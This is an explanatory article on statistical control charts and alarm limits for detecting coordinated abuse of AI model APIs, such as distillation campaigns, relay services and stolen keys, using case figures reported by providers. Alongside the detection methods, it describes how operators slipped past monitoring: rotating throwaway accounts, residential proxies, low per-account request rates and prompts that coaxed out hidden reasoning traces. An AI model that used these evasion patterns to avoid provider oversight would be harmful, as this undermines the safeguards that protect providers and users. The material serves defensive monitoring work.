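# Control charts and alert thresholds for detecting coordinated abuse of AI model APIs

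## What does coordinated abuse of an AI model API look like in usage data?

A control chart plots a measured quantity over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits computed from past measurements. Engineers developed the method in the 1920s to notice when a factory process had gone wrong. Companies that sell access to AI models have to decide when a change in an enormous flow of requests, nearly all of them harmless, deserves investigation. Much of the abuse they now report comes from large groups of accounts working together. No provider appears to have published a test of control charts against such groups, so the case for the method rests on statistical theory, experience in other fields and studies of public chat logs. It also depends on how abuse changes the numbers that a provider records.

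### Accounts, requests and alarms

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. A customer of an AI company opens an account, adds a payment method and receives a key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. Each request carries a prompt, the text for the model to work on. Providers often count a request and its reply together as one exchange. They usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average word. One request may hold ten tokens or a hundred thousand, so two accounts with the same number of requests can differ greatly in how many tokens they use.

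Providers also enforce rate limits, which cap the requests or tokens an account may send in a minute. These limits protect servers from overload but do little against a group, because an operator with a thousand accounts can send a thousand times as much as one account. For example, if the cap were 50 requests a minute, one account could send 72,000 a day without exceeding it. None of the campaigns with a known daily rate came close to that number per account.

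For each request, a provider can log the time, the account and key, the model, the number of input and output tokens, and the sender's network address. Sign-up adds an email address and a payment card, and sometimes a device. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, OpenAI began in early November 2026 to restrict how many paid accounts one device or payment card could support, which requires a record of both. Prompt text is harder to rely on because some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep the content. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life scientists that used such a service to hide what its users asked. Providers generally still keep counts and times under these agreements, at least for billing, which is one reason to want an alarm that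 works on counts.

An alarm is raised when a measured value crosses a limit. It may go to an analyst or directly trigger a restriction or ban. An alarm raised by harmless use is a false positive, while abuse that raises no alarm is a missed attack. A false-positive rate needs a stated unit, because one percent of requests, one percent of accounts and one percent of weeks can represent very different numbers of mistakes. False positives can cause users considerable trouble. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI banned a security researcher for reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account after eleven days. The same article cited unconfirmed complaints that a wave of bans in November also affected people who used only their own accounts for ordinary purposes. If a provider lowers its limit, it will miss fewer attacks but make more of these mistakes.

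### Kinds of coordinated abuse

A campaign here is activity by many accounts working for one operator towards one aim, and each of those accounts is a colluding account. The traces that campaigns leave in usage data vary considerably.

Illicit distillation is the kind of coordinated abuse that providers have documented best. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes illicit when someone does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer, which providers now tend to hide or summarise. In usage data, illicit distillation would probably appear as a very large number of requests that repeat the same structure and concentrate on a few valuable skills, such as coding.

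A relay is a service that forwards other people's requests to a model through accounts it controls. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but relays provide it. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of these services, known as "transfer stations", in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). A relay account can look like one customer with an improbable range of interests. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

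Relays also make it harder to define a campaign. Some save the exchanges they carry and sell them as training data, and Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. The requests come from real people asking genuine questions, so their content and timing may look normal, and the distillation happens later, outside the provider's logs.

Abuse through stolen keys looks different because the account has a history of legitimate use. According to Anthropic, criminals it linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from a victim's software vendors and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the thief's requests are added to the owner's. Comparing the account's usage with its own past ought to help, provided that the thief sends enough requests to change it noticeably.

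Operators can also split a harmful project into pieces that each look harmless. The closest documented example is a network of more than 20 dating apps, whose developer used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026, sent through resellers and many throwaway customer organisations. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charging scheme. The developer also gave separate jobs to other companies' models, so no single provider held the full record.

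### The documented campaigns

Nearly all public figures on distillation campaigns come from the companies that say they were the victims. These figures are allegations, and no outsider appears to have checked them. A provider can count requests from its own logs with some confidence, but it has to judge which accounts belong to the campaign. If it wrongly includes some low-volume accounts, its estimate of the average usage per colluding account will be too low.

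Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, gave one of the first counts, describing over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. One instruction told the model to think in the language of the user's question. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attack in real time. Google did not publish the number of accounts or the dates, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

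Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of taking more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The total comes to about 667 exchanges per account, but Anthropic did not state the period. For illustration, that would be about 22 a day over one month or 7 a day over three months. Usage per account also varied widely. Anthropic said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges for each of them.

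Anthropic's September report is more useful here because it gives a period and an account count for several cases. The largest concerns Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, allegedly rotated through 273 accounts over ten days in June, and Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the part of the operation that cleaned up captured reasoning traces. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations to Claude in more than 400,000 requests over 20 days from more than 1,500 accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently passed its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through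 5,380 accounts. For DeepSeek, Anthropic reported over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July but gave no account count.

Of these cases, OpenAI's had the suspicious activity spread most thinly across users. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, published by the security news site CyberScoop, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but said it did not know whether all the activity was connected. Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for naming Moonshot.

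The table divides each count by the accounts and the days.

| Case | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | 1 | about 857 | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu, trace cleaning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 282 | Anthropic, September |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 20 | about 13 | Anthropic, September |
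| Moonshot, relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 | Anthropic, September |
| Users extracting OpenAI's reasoning traces | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 | Johnson |
| DeepSeek, July | over 12.1 million | not stated | 14 | unknown | Anthropic, September |
| Three companies together | over 16 million | about 24,000 | not stated | unknown | Anthropic, February |
| Users extracting Gemini's reasoning traces | over 100,000 | not stated | not stated | unknown | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

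These rates are rough because they assume that every account was active every day. Zhipu's accounts took turns, so they almost certainly were not. If only 27 of the 273 had been in use at any one time (an invented figure), each would have sent about 2,850 requests a day, ten times the rate in the table. The average also understates the rate of active accounts when an operator replaces banned ones. Zhipu's rate is also uncertain because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the company in the same ten days. If all of them went through the 273 accounts, the average rises to about 1,100 a day.

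Moonshot's figure of 6 describes a single episode. Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges for the company between May and July, or about 250,000 a day, compared with 30,000 a day in the relay episode. The number of accounts behind the rest is unknown. OpenAI's figure covers only prompts that matched the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. The providers published request counts but not token counts, so an account with a low rate in the table may still have drawn unusually long replies.

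### Loud accounts and quiet ones

Even so, the rates differ by a factor of about 400, which is probably too much for the caveats to explain. An account that sends 857 requests a day averages one every 100 seconds, around the clock. Whether that rate stands out depends on which other accounts the provider compares it with. It would be obvious among personal accounts but might not be among business accounts, where a customer-service bot can easily send more, as can a coding agent, which makes a new request at each step of its work.

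Two, six or thirteen requests a day is ordinary for almost any group of customers. In a low-rate attack, each account's usage stays within the ordinary range, so no per-account volume limit can catch the attack without also flagging a large share of honest customers. NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, but this would help only against high-volume accounts.

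A campaign that doesn't show up in any single account can also be practically invisible in the total across all accounts. If a provider handled a billion requests a day (a figure invented for illustration), Alibaba's peak would raise the daily total by 0.3 percent. The OpenAI case, at 8,000 prompts a day, would raise it by 0.0008 percent, which is too small to distinguish from normal week-to-week variation.

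It may still stand out in a narrower count. Presumably, very few people have an honest reason to paste encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and ask for a transcript, so on a chart of such requests alone, 8,000 in a day would far exceed any earlier count. But somebody has to know to count them. Johnson wrote that OpenAI first spotted low-level activity on 1 July, almost four weeks before the disruption, whereas OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* mentions only the "earliest observed activity" in the first week of July. That wording leaves open whether staff noticed the prompts at the time or found them in the logs afterwards, which matters a great deal when judging an alarm system.

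Some campaigns produce clearly unusual usage in each account, while others show up only in totals across accounts or in something the accounts share. Providers already make a similar distinction in their defences. For example, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, treats protecting individual requests separately from investigating coordinated campaigns.

### How providers linked the accounts

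Coordinated accounts can send the same text. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators inserted a fixed prompt into every request to force Claude to write its reasoning between text tags. In February, Anthropic had given an approximate example of a repeated prompt, which asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic was suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. Repetition alone is weak evidence of abuse, since thousands of strangers who install the same writing tool will also send the same hidden instructions. This is benign coordination, in which ordinary users behave alike without working for anyone.

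Payment and timing also helped Anthropic link accounts. In the February DeepSeek case, Anthropic reported identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, and concluded that the operator was balancing its load across accounts. These signs are hard to explain by many people using the same popular tool, particularly when they appear together. They also depend on some carelessness by the operator. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from private homes. Each of these removes a link that an investigator might have used.

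Network addresses and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt) helped Anthropic group accounts and identify the company behind them. Anthropic said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Moonshot had used several types of account, which made the activity harder to recognise as one operation. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. When accounts switch abruptly at the same time, it is good evidence that they belong together, although many honest customers also move to a new model on its first day.

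Linked accounts do not always share an aim. One relay network in Anthropic's February report ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In September, Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Such accounts share an operator, the relay, but serve several campaigns at once, so a provider that bans the whole group will stop the distillers and also cut off the relay's other customers. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), another Chinese report, OpenAI routinely bans entire networks, removing thousands of accounts a week and in some weeks tens of thousands.

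Anthropic has listed the evidence that tied accounts together but has not disclosed which signal first prompted its investigations. Some may have started with a jump in volume, and others with a tip from another company, since Anthropic mentioned corroboration from industry partners. The table includes only campaigns that a provider eventually found, so the usage patterns of undetected colluding accounts remain unknown.

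## How does a control chart turn past usage into an alarm limit?

The number of requests an AI provider receives changes from day to day, even when nothing is wrong. IEEE's *Control charts* credits the method to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who divided variation into two kinds. Common-cause variation comes from the many small influences that are always present, such as how many customers are working and how long their documents are. Special-cause variation has a particular source that somebody could trace, such as a faulty program that keeps resending the same request, or a distillation campaign.

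An alarm on a control chart means a special cause is probably present, but doesn't identify it. Most special causes in API traffic are presumably harmless, since product launches, outages and large new customers all change usage. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate an account or a period, but is weak grounds by itself for banning anyone.

### The baseline and the limits

Statisticians build and use a control chart in two phases. In Phase I, they collect past measurements, called the baseline, and calculate limits from them. In Phase II, which the textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes as real-time monitoring, they compare each new measurement with those limits.

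Suppose a provider monitors daily sign-ups, which averaged 12,000 over the past 60 days with a standard deviation (a measure of how far values typically lie from their mean) of 500. The chart's centre line is the mean. The upper control limit is three standard deviations above it, at 13,500, and the lower control limit is three below, at 10,500. A day with 13,400 sign-ups would not raise an alarm, but a day with 13,700 would.

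Before relying on these limits, the provider has to check the baseline. If a new model came out during the 60 days and sign-ups jumped to 16,000, that day alone would raise the upper limit from 13,500 to about 14,200. The provider knows the cause, so it should remove the day and recalculate the limits. Maghsoodloo, in lecture notes from Auburn University, treats a high point with no known cause as a false alarm and keeps it in the data. That makes sense in a factory, because deleting every inconvenient value would make the limits too narrow. It is riskier for a provider, because an unnoticed abuse campaign also looks like an unexplained high day.

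Limits also go out of date. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* proposes a framework for setting up, using and maintaining control charts. Maintenance would be important for an AI provider because its traffic can grow a great deal in a few months.

### How often harmless traffic raises an alarm

Setting the limits three standard deviations from the mean is a convention. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each point has a 0.135 percent chance of landing above the upper limit and the same chance of landing below the lower one, so 0.27 percent of points will be false alarms. *What are Control Charts?*, from the handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, calls a risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary" and says it could just as well be one in a hundred or larger, depending on how much risk the managers will accept.

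An alarm probability is often easier to think about as a waiting time. The average run length, L, is the expected number of points until an alarm. Suppose each point raises an alarm with probability p, independently of the others. The first point counts as one, and with probability 1 − p the wait then starts again. So L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p. When p is 0.0027, L is about 370. An hourly chart of harmless traffic would therefore raise a false alarm about once every 15 days, and a daily chart about once a year.

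These are averages, and the actual waits vary widely. Half the time, the first false alarm arrives within 257 points, and an hourly chart has a 6 percent chance of producing one on its first day. A provider that cares only about rising usage can ignore the lower limit, which doubles the average wait to about 741 points. But it would then miss sudden drops, which can mean that the logging has broken.

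Average run length also measures how long a chart takes to react to a real change, in which case a provider wants it to be short. If sign-ups in the example rose permanently from 12,000 to 12,500 a day, they would exceed the limit of 13,500 on only about 2.3 percent of days, so the alarm would take 44 days on average to go off.

Run rules shorten this delay by considering several points together. The classic set comes from the manufacturer Western Electric in the 1950s. It keeps the three-standard-deviation limits and adds three more grounds for an alarm:

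- two out of three consecutive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre line, on the same side;
- four out of five lie more than one standard deviation from it, on the same side;
- eight in a row lie on the same side, at any distance.

Each rule adds false alarms. When traffic is harmless, a point is equally likely to fall above or below the centre line, so eight in a row on one side is as likely as eight heads or eight tails in a row. That takes 255 coin tosses on average, so this rule alone would raise more false alarms than the original limits do. In *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, Champ and Woodall (1987) calculated that using all four rules together reduces the average run length in harmless traffic from 370 points to about 92.

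| Alarm raised by | Average run length, harmless traffic | Hourly chart | Daily chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit only | 741 points | 31 days | 2 years |
| Either limit | 370 points | 15 days | 1 year |
| Either limit and three run rules | about 92 points | 4 days | 3 months |

The extra alarms come with better detection of lasting shifts. Quesenberry (1993), in *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables*, compared several tests for such shifts and found that the single-point test generally had poor sensitivity, while the four-out-of-five rule performed well overall. The most sensitive were CUSUM and EWMA charts, which carry evidence forward from one point to the next. A provider should choose its rules before looking at the chart, as Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules* advises. An analyst who tries one rule after another on the same data will usually find an alarm somewhere.

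### What to chart

A control chart works on any number a provider can record regularly, and which number the provider charts probably matters more than which rule it uses. Total requests or tokens per hour are the easiest to chart, but tokens per account per day are more useful for spotting a stolen key.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three further measures in their September advisory. The first is the ratio between a customer's subscription and actual usage. The agencies say that the Chinese companies saved money by buying flat-price premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade-press account of the advisory, adds that one of the companies, StepFun, pooled employees' accounts and balanced sessions across those accounts. A shared account may run close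 to its maximum every day, while a single subscriber sleeps, takes weekends off and often leaves much of the allowance unused.

New accounts that start at maximum usage stand out because most honest customers presumably try a service before they depend on it, so their usage grows over days or weeks. An account opened for a campaign can have work ready from the start. The agencies' remaining measure is "enterprise-scale throughput", meaning the volume expected of a large business, which is most suspicious when the account claims to belong to an individual.

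The advisory's summary gives no numbers for these measures, so a provider still has to decide what ratio or volume is too high. Honest customers make that difficult. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that heavy business workloads produce some of the same signals, and concludes that volume alone cannot establish abuse. For example, a company that moves a finished product from another AI provider will open a new account and run it at full load from the first day.

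A provider can get around part of this problem by charting how many accounts show a signal, instead of judging each account separately. Suppose that about 200 new accounts a day normally reach maximum usage within 24 hours of opening. Any one of them could be a legitimate business. If an operator opened 300 accounts on the same day and ran them all at maximum usage, the count would jump to about 500, which is hard to explain by chance. The chart wouldn't show which 300 accounts were responsible, and it would work much less well if the operator opened them gradually.

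### Count limits for a single account

For counts, the standard deviation can be calculated from the mean alone, rather than measured separately from the baseline. If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*, university slides). The standard deviation is therefore the square root of the mean, and the upper limit is the mean plus three times its square root.

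The accounts in the Moonshot relay case averaged about 6 requests a day. For an honest account with the same average, the upper limit is 6 + 3 × √6, or about 13.3, so the chart raises an alarm when the account sends 14 or more requests in a day. The lower limit would be negative, so the chart has none.

False alarms are more likely than they would be if counts followed a bell curve. A Poisson variable with a mean of 6 reaches 14 or more with a probability of about 0.0036, which is 2.7 times the nominal 0.00135. This happens because small counts are skewed. They cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be very high. In a more extreme example from NIST, the mean is 0.8, the limit is 3.48, and the probability of exceeding it is 0.009. An account averaging 0.8 requests a day would therefore raise a false alarm about once every 110 days, by sending four or more.

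A provider can fix this by calculating the Poisson probabilities directly and choosing the limit that gives the rate it wants. Raising the alarm at 15 instead of 14 lowers the probability to 0.0014. Analyse-it mentions such probability limits as an alternative to counting standard deviations, and they take very little computation. For accounts with low usage, there seems to be little reason to prefer the square-root formula.

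The more serious problem is that people do not send requests independently at a constant rate. They ask one question, then five follow-up questions, and then nothing until the next assignment is due. An account that sends 30 requests every fifth day and none in between averages 6 a day, and the chart would raise an alarm every time the account was used. For such accounts, the provider has to measure the spread in the baseline data, or count requests over a longer period such as a week.

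### Why the formula fails on large totals

The square-root formula is much less accurate for totals. Suppose a hypothetical provider receives an average of 10 million requests an hour. The square root is about 3,160, so the limits lie about 9,500 requests, or about 0.1 percent, either side of the mean. A real service is unlikely to be that steady. If the standard deviation were 2 percent of the mean, about 96 percent of ordinary hours would raise an alarm.

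The formula fails because customers do not act independently. Its limits are narrow relative to total usage because independent choices largely cancel out in a big total. But a public holiday, an outage at a competitor or a popular new app can move many customers in the same direction at once, so their changes add up instead of canceling out.

If shared influences give the underlying rate a standard deviation of 2 percent, they add (0.02 × mean)² to the variance. For the account that averages 6 requests a day, this adds 0.014 to a variance of 6, which makes no practical difference. For the hourly total, it adds 40 billion to a variance of 10 million. The added variance equals the original variance when the mean is 2,500, so under these assumptions the formula's limits are already clearly too narrow for counts in the low thousands.

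Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the data vary more than the assumed distribution allows. According to Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, engineers at Western Electric knew about it in the 1950s and dealt with it by calculating limits from the differences between successive points. That works well when every point summarises roughly the same number of cases. When those numbers differ a lot, the limits should be wider for points based on fewer cases, but this method makes them all equally wide.

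Laney's correction keeps limits whose width varies with the number of subscribers. Suppose a provider charts the daily share of subscribers who use more than 90 percent of their allowance. For a share p among n subscribers, the textbook standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Laney divides each day's distance from the mean share by that day's textbook standard deviation. If the textbook formula were right, the resulting scores would have a standard deviation of 1. Laney estimates their actual standard deviation by averaging the absolute differences between successive scores and dividing by 1.128, the average gap between two independent normal values with a standard deviation of 1. The correction then multiplies the width of the original limits by this estimate. If the estimate is close to 1, the chart hardly changes, so a provider loses little by using the correction routinely.

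The textbook chapter *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* applies the correction to emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which received roughly 280,000 patients a week. Over 20 weeks, they saw an average of 95.3 percent of patients within four hours. The ordinary formula sets limits 0.12 percentage points above and below that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. Laney's multiplier, about 10.6 for these data, widens the limits to about 1.3 percentage points either way, and all 20 weeks fall inside.

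This correction isn't obviously right, because it treats all the ordinary week-to-week variation as common-cause variation. If the hospitals performed badly in some of those weeks for reasons that somebody could have found, the wider limits hide it. Mohammed and Laney (2006) acknowledge in *Overdispersion in health care performance data* that the statistician David Spiegelhalter favoured a different correction, a random-effects model, which adds a separate term for the shared variation instead of multiplying the existing limits.

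The two corrections can differ a lot for API traffic, because volume falls at night. Laney's limits still depend on the square root of volume, so they widen in percentage terms as volume drops. But a shared influence may well change traffic by the same percentage on a quiet night as on a busy afternoon. Suppose again that the standard deviation is 2 percent at all hours. A multiplier fitted at 10 million requests an hour would give 4 percent at 2.5 million, making the night-time limits twice as wide as they should be. An added term would avoid this. Neither correction removes the daily cycle, which a provider has to handle separately.

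A campaign can also add many requests without pushing the total past a realistic limit. With a standard deviation of 2 percent, the upper limit is 600,000 requests above the mean of 10 million. Alibaba's alleged peak was only about 125,000 requests an hour, assuming the traffic was even.

### Accounts without a history

A limit based on an account's past usage can't be set until the account has some history. Splunk's published detection rule *Abnormally High Number Of Cloud Infrastructure API Calls* illustrates this difficulty. It covers calls to cloud computing services, not AI models, but an AI provider could write a very similar rule for its customers. Every hour, the rule counts each user's successful calls and compares them with that user's record for the same four-hour block of the day, with separate records for weekdays and weekends. It treats the most extreme 0.5 percent of the estimated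 distribution as unusual and reports only the high values.

The rule skips any user with fewer than 16 past values for the relevant block. Someone who uses the service for one hour in the same block each working day would need more than three weeks to collect that many, and until then no volume of use would raise an alarm. Other security products have similar gaps. Palo Alto Networks' *Multiple suspicious user accounts were created* (2026) lists a 30-day training period for its alert, while the Zhipu operation that Anthropic described lasted ten days. Banning accounts makes the gap worse. Anthropic observed that a new account replaces each banned one, so a provider that enforces its rules vigorously will face a steady supply of accounts without a baseline.

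A shorter baseline creates a different problem, because it makes the estimated standard deviation less accurate. Limits based on five measurements are very unreliable. Even with 30 independent measurements, the estimate is typically about 13 percent too high or too low. If it is 13 percent too low, the limits sit at 2.6 true standard deviations instead of 3, and false alarms are more than three times as frequent.

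Self-starting charts, which the statistician Douglas Hawkins developed in the 1980s, account for this uncertainty explicitly. The chart compares each new value with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones, so it needs no separate baseline phase. Its limit is very wide at first and narrows as values accumulate. The width comes from Student's t distribution, which describes how far a new value can plausibly lie from the mean when the standard deviation is itself an estimate. Quesenberry's Q-charts use the same principle.

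Suppose an account sends 5, 7, 6, 4 and 8 requests on its first five days, and treat the counts as roughly normal. On the third day, the account could send 414 requests without raising an alarm, because the limit is based on only two earlier counts. On the sixth day, the alarm would come at 18 requests, and after a month with the same mean and spread, it would come at 12. Adding three standard deviations to the mean would set the sixth-day alarm at 11, which is far too strict after five days.

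A self-starting chart compares an account with its own history, so it can catch one that behaves normally for a week or two and then changes. An account that is abusive from the start gives the chart no change to detect. The agencies warn about this pattern, in which an account runs at maximum usage every day from the first.

The other approach is to borrow a limit from similar accounts. A provider can look at everyone who opened the same type of account in the past few months and see how much they used on their first day. Suppose that 99.5 percent of new personal accounts used fewer than 400,000 tokens. The provider can apply that limit to a new personal account from its first request. A few customers probably use vastly more than the rest, so a percentile is a better guide than the mean plus three standard deviations. If new accounts behave like earlier ones, at most 0.5 percent of them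 will trigger a false alarm. At 12,000 sign-ups a day, that is still up to 60 false alarms.

The alarm limit depends heavily on which accounts the provider groups together as similar. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* warns that baselines may not capture the legitimate diversity of usage. If a group mixes students with software companies, the limit will be far too high for the students and too low for the companies. Narrower groups help, but they contain fewer accounts, and a customer can often choose its group by stating a different purpose at sign-up.

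The provider can combine the two approaches by starting each account on its group's limit and giving the account's own record more weight as that record grows. The provider would be sensible to keep the group's limit as a ceiling until somebody has reviewed the account. Otherwise, an account could get a high limit by using the API heavily from the beginning. Even this combination would do little to detect low-rate attacks such as the Moonshot relay.

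## What do Six Sigma and tolerance limits say about where to set the limit?

A rate limit of 50 requests a minute and a control limit of 14 requests a day are both upper bounds on an account's usage, but a provider sets them differently. The rate limit is a specification limit, the engineering term for a bound on what is acceptable. In a factory, specification limits come from the product's purpose. A shaft that is too thick won't fit its bearing, however consistently the machine makes it. An AI provider bases its specification limits on server capacity, prices and contracts, and its control limits on past behaviour.

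An account can cross its control limit without reaching its quota, and vice versa. If a student who normally sends 6 requests a day sends 40, the account crosses its control limit but probably no quota. A customer-service bot that reaches its quota every afternoon stays within its control limit because that usage matches its baseline.

A tolerance limit describes a population, for example "with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of personal accounts send fewer than 400 requests a day". The provider has to state a confidence because it calculates the limit from a sample, which may by chance contain too few heavy users. The name can be confusing because engineers also use "tolerance" for the permitted range of a part, which is a specification.

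These distinctions matter because the best-known number in quality control, 3.4 defects per million, is the rate at which output falls outside specification limits, but it is easily mistaken for a false-alarm rate.

### Where 3.4 defects per million comes from

Six Sigma is a quality programme that Motorola began in the mid-1980s. Its statistical goal, as the statistician John Ramberg explained in Quality Digest in 2000, is a process so consistent that each specification limit lies six standard deviations (sigmas) from the target. If the measurements follow a normal distribution centred on the target, about two per billion fall outside the limits. Six Sigma also allows for the mean to drift by 1.5 standard deviations towards one limit. That limit is then 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, and 3.4 measurements per million fall beyond it. Practically none fall beyond the opposite limit,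 which is now 7.5 standard deviations away.

Bill Smith, the Motorola engineer who originated Six Sigma, had noticed that products failed in use far more often than final tests predicted. According to Ramberg, Smith blamed the products' growing complexity and the drift of process means away from their targets. With specification limits at three standard deviations, 2,700 parts in a million are defective. At that rate, 93 percent of devices with 1,000 parts will contain at least one defective part, compared with 0.3 percent at a rate of 3.4 in a million.

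Mikel Harry, who developed the programme with Smith, recalled on the trade site iSixSigma that Smith thought a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations was typical. Motorola's usual design margin was four standard deviations, and such a shift would reduce it to 2.5. Smith therefore wanted a margin of six.

Most critics of the 1.5 sigma shift accept that processes drift but object to assuming that the drift has a fixed size. *The Problem With Sigma Levels* (Wheeler, 2026) calls the shift "spurious" and describes clients' processes that moved by 8 or 9 standard deviations, and one that moved by up to 30. *A Note for 1.5σ Shift of Six Sigma* (Park, 2022) found no research or theory that explains the number. The most plausible reason in Park's review is Bothe's calculation that a control chart that plots averages of four measurements has an even chance of catching a 1.5 sigma shift at each point,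 so smaller shifts can easily last for a while. But that chance depends on averaging four measurements, and is only 6.7 percent on a chart of single values.

Ramberg replied to such criticism that a drift of 1.5 standard deviations may be a bit large, but that assuming the mean stays exactly on target is more ridiculous. This seems a sound argument for a generous safety margin, but it doesn't justify 3.4 defects per million in particular, since limits at five standard deviations with a drift of 0.5 would give the same figure.

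### Why the figure is not a false-alarm rate

A contributor to the forum thread *What is the conversion for PPM defects vs. Sigma Equivalents?* quotes Mario Perez-Wilson, who helped introduce Six Sigma at Motorola, describing 3.4 defects per million as a worst-case "warranty" to customers and not the level Motorola expected. The figure is the share of products that would be unacceptable after the process has gone wrong, so it is not a false-alarm rate, which applies while nothing is wrong.

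Six Sigma's figure of 3.4 defects per million would become a detection rate if a provider used the same limit for alarms. With an upper control limit six standard deviations above the mean, and measurements that followed a bell curve, the false-alarm rate would be about one in a billion. If usage rose by 1.5 standard deviations, the chance of detecting the rise would be 3.4 in a million at each point. On a daily chart, the provider would wait about 800 years on average for that alarm, compared with 15 days if the limit were at three standard deviations.

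A factory reaches six sigma by making its parts more uniform, so that more standard deviations fit inside fixed tolerance limits. An API provider can't make its customers more uniform, so it can only move the alert limit outwards, which makes the alarm less sensitive.

On real usage, a limit of six standard deviations would not produce a false alarm rate close to 3.4 per million. The figure is still appealing because a provider that checks a million accounts every day, like a manufacturer whose product has a million parts, will see errors daily even if the error rate is very small. At 3.4 per million, the provider would get three or four false alarms a day.

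### What skewed usage does to the limit

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of usage follows a bell curve, is a common model for usage dominated by a few very heavy users. For example, if a million honest accounts follow this distribution with a median of 10 requests a day and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural log scale, about two thirds of them send between 2 and 45 requests a day.

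The heavy users raise the mean to about 31 and the standard deviation to about 90, so the mean plus six standard deviations is about 569 requests. Dividing this limit by the median, taking the logarithm and dividing by 1.5 shows that it is only 2.69 standard deviations above the mean on the log scale. About 3.5 accounts in 1,000 exceed it, or some 3,500 of the million, which is roughly a thousand times the Six Sigma figure.

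Moving the limit further out helps surprisingly little. At three standard deviations, the limit would be about 300 requests and would flag 1.2 percent of accounts. Doubling the distance to six standard deviations removes about 70 percent of the false alarms. If request counts followed a bell curve, it would remove all but about one in a million.

To flag only 3.4 accounts in a million, the provider would need a limit of about 8,500 requests a day, which is 95 standard deviations above the mean. The accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign, at about 857 requests a day, would have stayed far below that limit. They would have exceeded the limit of 569, but so would thousands of honest accounts.

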